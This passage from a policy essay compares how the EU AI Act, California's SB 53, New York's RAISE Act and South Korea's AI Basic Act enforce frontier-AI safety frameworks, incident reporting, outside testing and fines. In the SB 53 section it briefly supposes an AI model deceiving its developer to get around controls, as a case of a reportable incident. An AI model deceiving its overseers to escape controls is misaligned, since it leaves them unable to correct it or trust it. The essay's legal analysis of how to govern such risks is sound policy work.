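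The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The procedure for these investigations is only a few months old. It gives companies the right to see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

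The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption includes testing. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers apply only once a model leaves the laboratory, whereas the Seoul commitments also cover development. The AI convention has a similar exemption.

The incidents also tested the reporting duty. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned about the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

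The AI Office's capacity may limit it as much as its legal powers do. Shortly before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 have to cover every advanced model on the EU market, while METR has six researchers working inside Anthropic alone.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Of the four laws, SB 53 is the closest to the Seoul text. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it.

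SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But it lets the company set the thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do.

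Companies therefore have a reason to promise less in the document that a court can enforce. Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" was partly about this.

SB 53 deals better with quiet retreats like those Stelling and colleagues found. A company can still weaken its framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

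Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face hack apparently hurt nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

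Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. However, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a small one that stays silent breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The legislature cut the maximum fine for large developers from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large, and bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

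### What happens to a promise about outside testers

SB 53 includes requirements much like the Seoul promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can apparently still say that they weren't involved at all.

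If the earlier hypothetical company gives a false answer about outside safety tests that never took place, the Seoul commitments provide for no response. Under SB 53, however, the company has probably broken the law twice, by making a false statement about its framework and by failing to follow it.

The company could defend itself against the first charge by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, for example because forged test reports had misled its compliance team. SB 53 provides no such defence for the second charge. California's Attorney General could sue over both and seek up to $1 million per violation.

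Enforcing SB 53 depends on someone discovering violations. The law protects employees who report them to the Attorney General only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, although a contractor might be the person who knows that a developer's tests never took place.

The AI Office can question model providers without waiting for an informant. Its first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, according to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, whom Constantin quotes. The office can ask a company who tested a model, and the company has to answer. The Hiroshima framework lacks something close to this power.

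### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and adhere to safety frameworks and to report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. When she signed the first version, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

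Much of the final text of New York's RAISE Act follows California's law, but New York adds a dedicated regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish an annual report, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025). The office can also write detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That could make the RAISE Act the more demanding of the two state laws, because the office can clarify a vague duty without new legislation. The office's work may also come closest to the individual review that the AI instruments lack, if its annual reports reach conclusions about named companies.

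South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and is home to two signatories, Naver and Samsung. Its AI Basic Act can require operators of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks and to set up risk management. The criteria for these systems include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea, may need to appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

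For now, the ministry mostly helps companies comply. It runs a help desk, has published guidelines and is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Even after that, a maximum fine of about $20,000 will hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing. The ministry's power to order corrections or suspensions is likely to matter more.

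### Did the promises prepare the way for law or delay it?

The voluntary commitments gave California's legislators a working model of the safety framework they wanted to require. The legislators wrote in the statute that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become compulsory. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 on similar grounds, saying it would formalise what leading developers already did.

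In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett made the opposite argument about pollution, that companies cut it voluntarily partly to keep campaigners from pressing for laws. The UK government fitted this pattern when Computer Weekly asked it about mandatory AI commitments and it pointed to the voluntary ones from Seoul.

The state laws also ended up close to what companies were already doing. California's legislators narrowed the definition of an incident and made assessments of internal models confidential. In New York, technology companies lobbied hard and the governor softened the bill, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). But companies would have lobbied against strict laws with or without the Seoul commitments, so this is weak evidence that those commitments caused the delay.

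Neither argument explains the EU's law well. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, about three weeks after the Seoul summit and after years of negotiation, so the summit can hardly have caused or delayed it. The law may instead have influenced how companies carried out their voluntary commitments, since the Future of Life Institute noticed that several American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

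The argument that the voluntary commitments helped lead to legislation has more direct support, because anyone can compare SB 53 with the Seoul text. The commitments did less to prepare legislators for the hardest question, how much risk is too much, which California also left to the companies.

### Who and what the laws miss

A developer can stay outside all four laws by keeping its models below the thresholds or out of these markets. Four of the eight Seoul signatories without a proper framework are based in China or Abu Dhabi. The EU can regulate them if they offer a model there, and its power to restrict the model's sale then works a little like the ozone treaty's trade measures. California's statute isn't limited to Californian companies, but its Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a firm with no business in the United States.

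The American laws could also change. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

None of the laws is formally linked to the OECD or the Seoul commitments. In California, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute mentions no international body. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous. A company could therefore report a serious incident in California without any change to its entry on the OECD's register.

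The AI convention is formally linked to the AI Act, through which the EU is implementing it. The EU's first report to the Conference of the Parties could describe what the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic and what it did with their answers, though much of that information will be confidential.

The OECD could use these laws without waiting for a treaty. A public judgment or fine against a company would be better evidence for delisting it than anything the OECD is likely to gather itself. The OECD could ask every registered company to disclose such judgments or fines in its next annual report.
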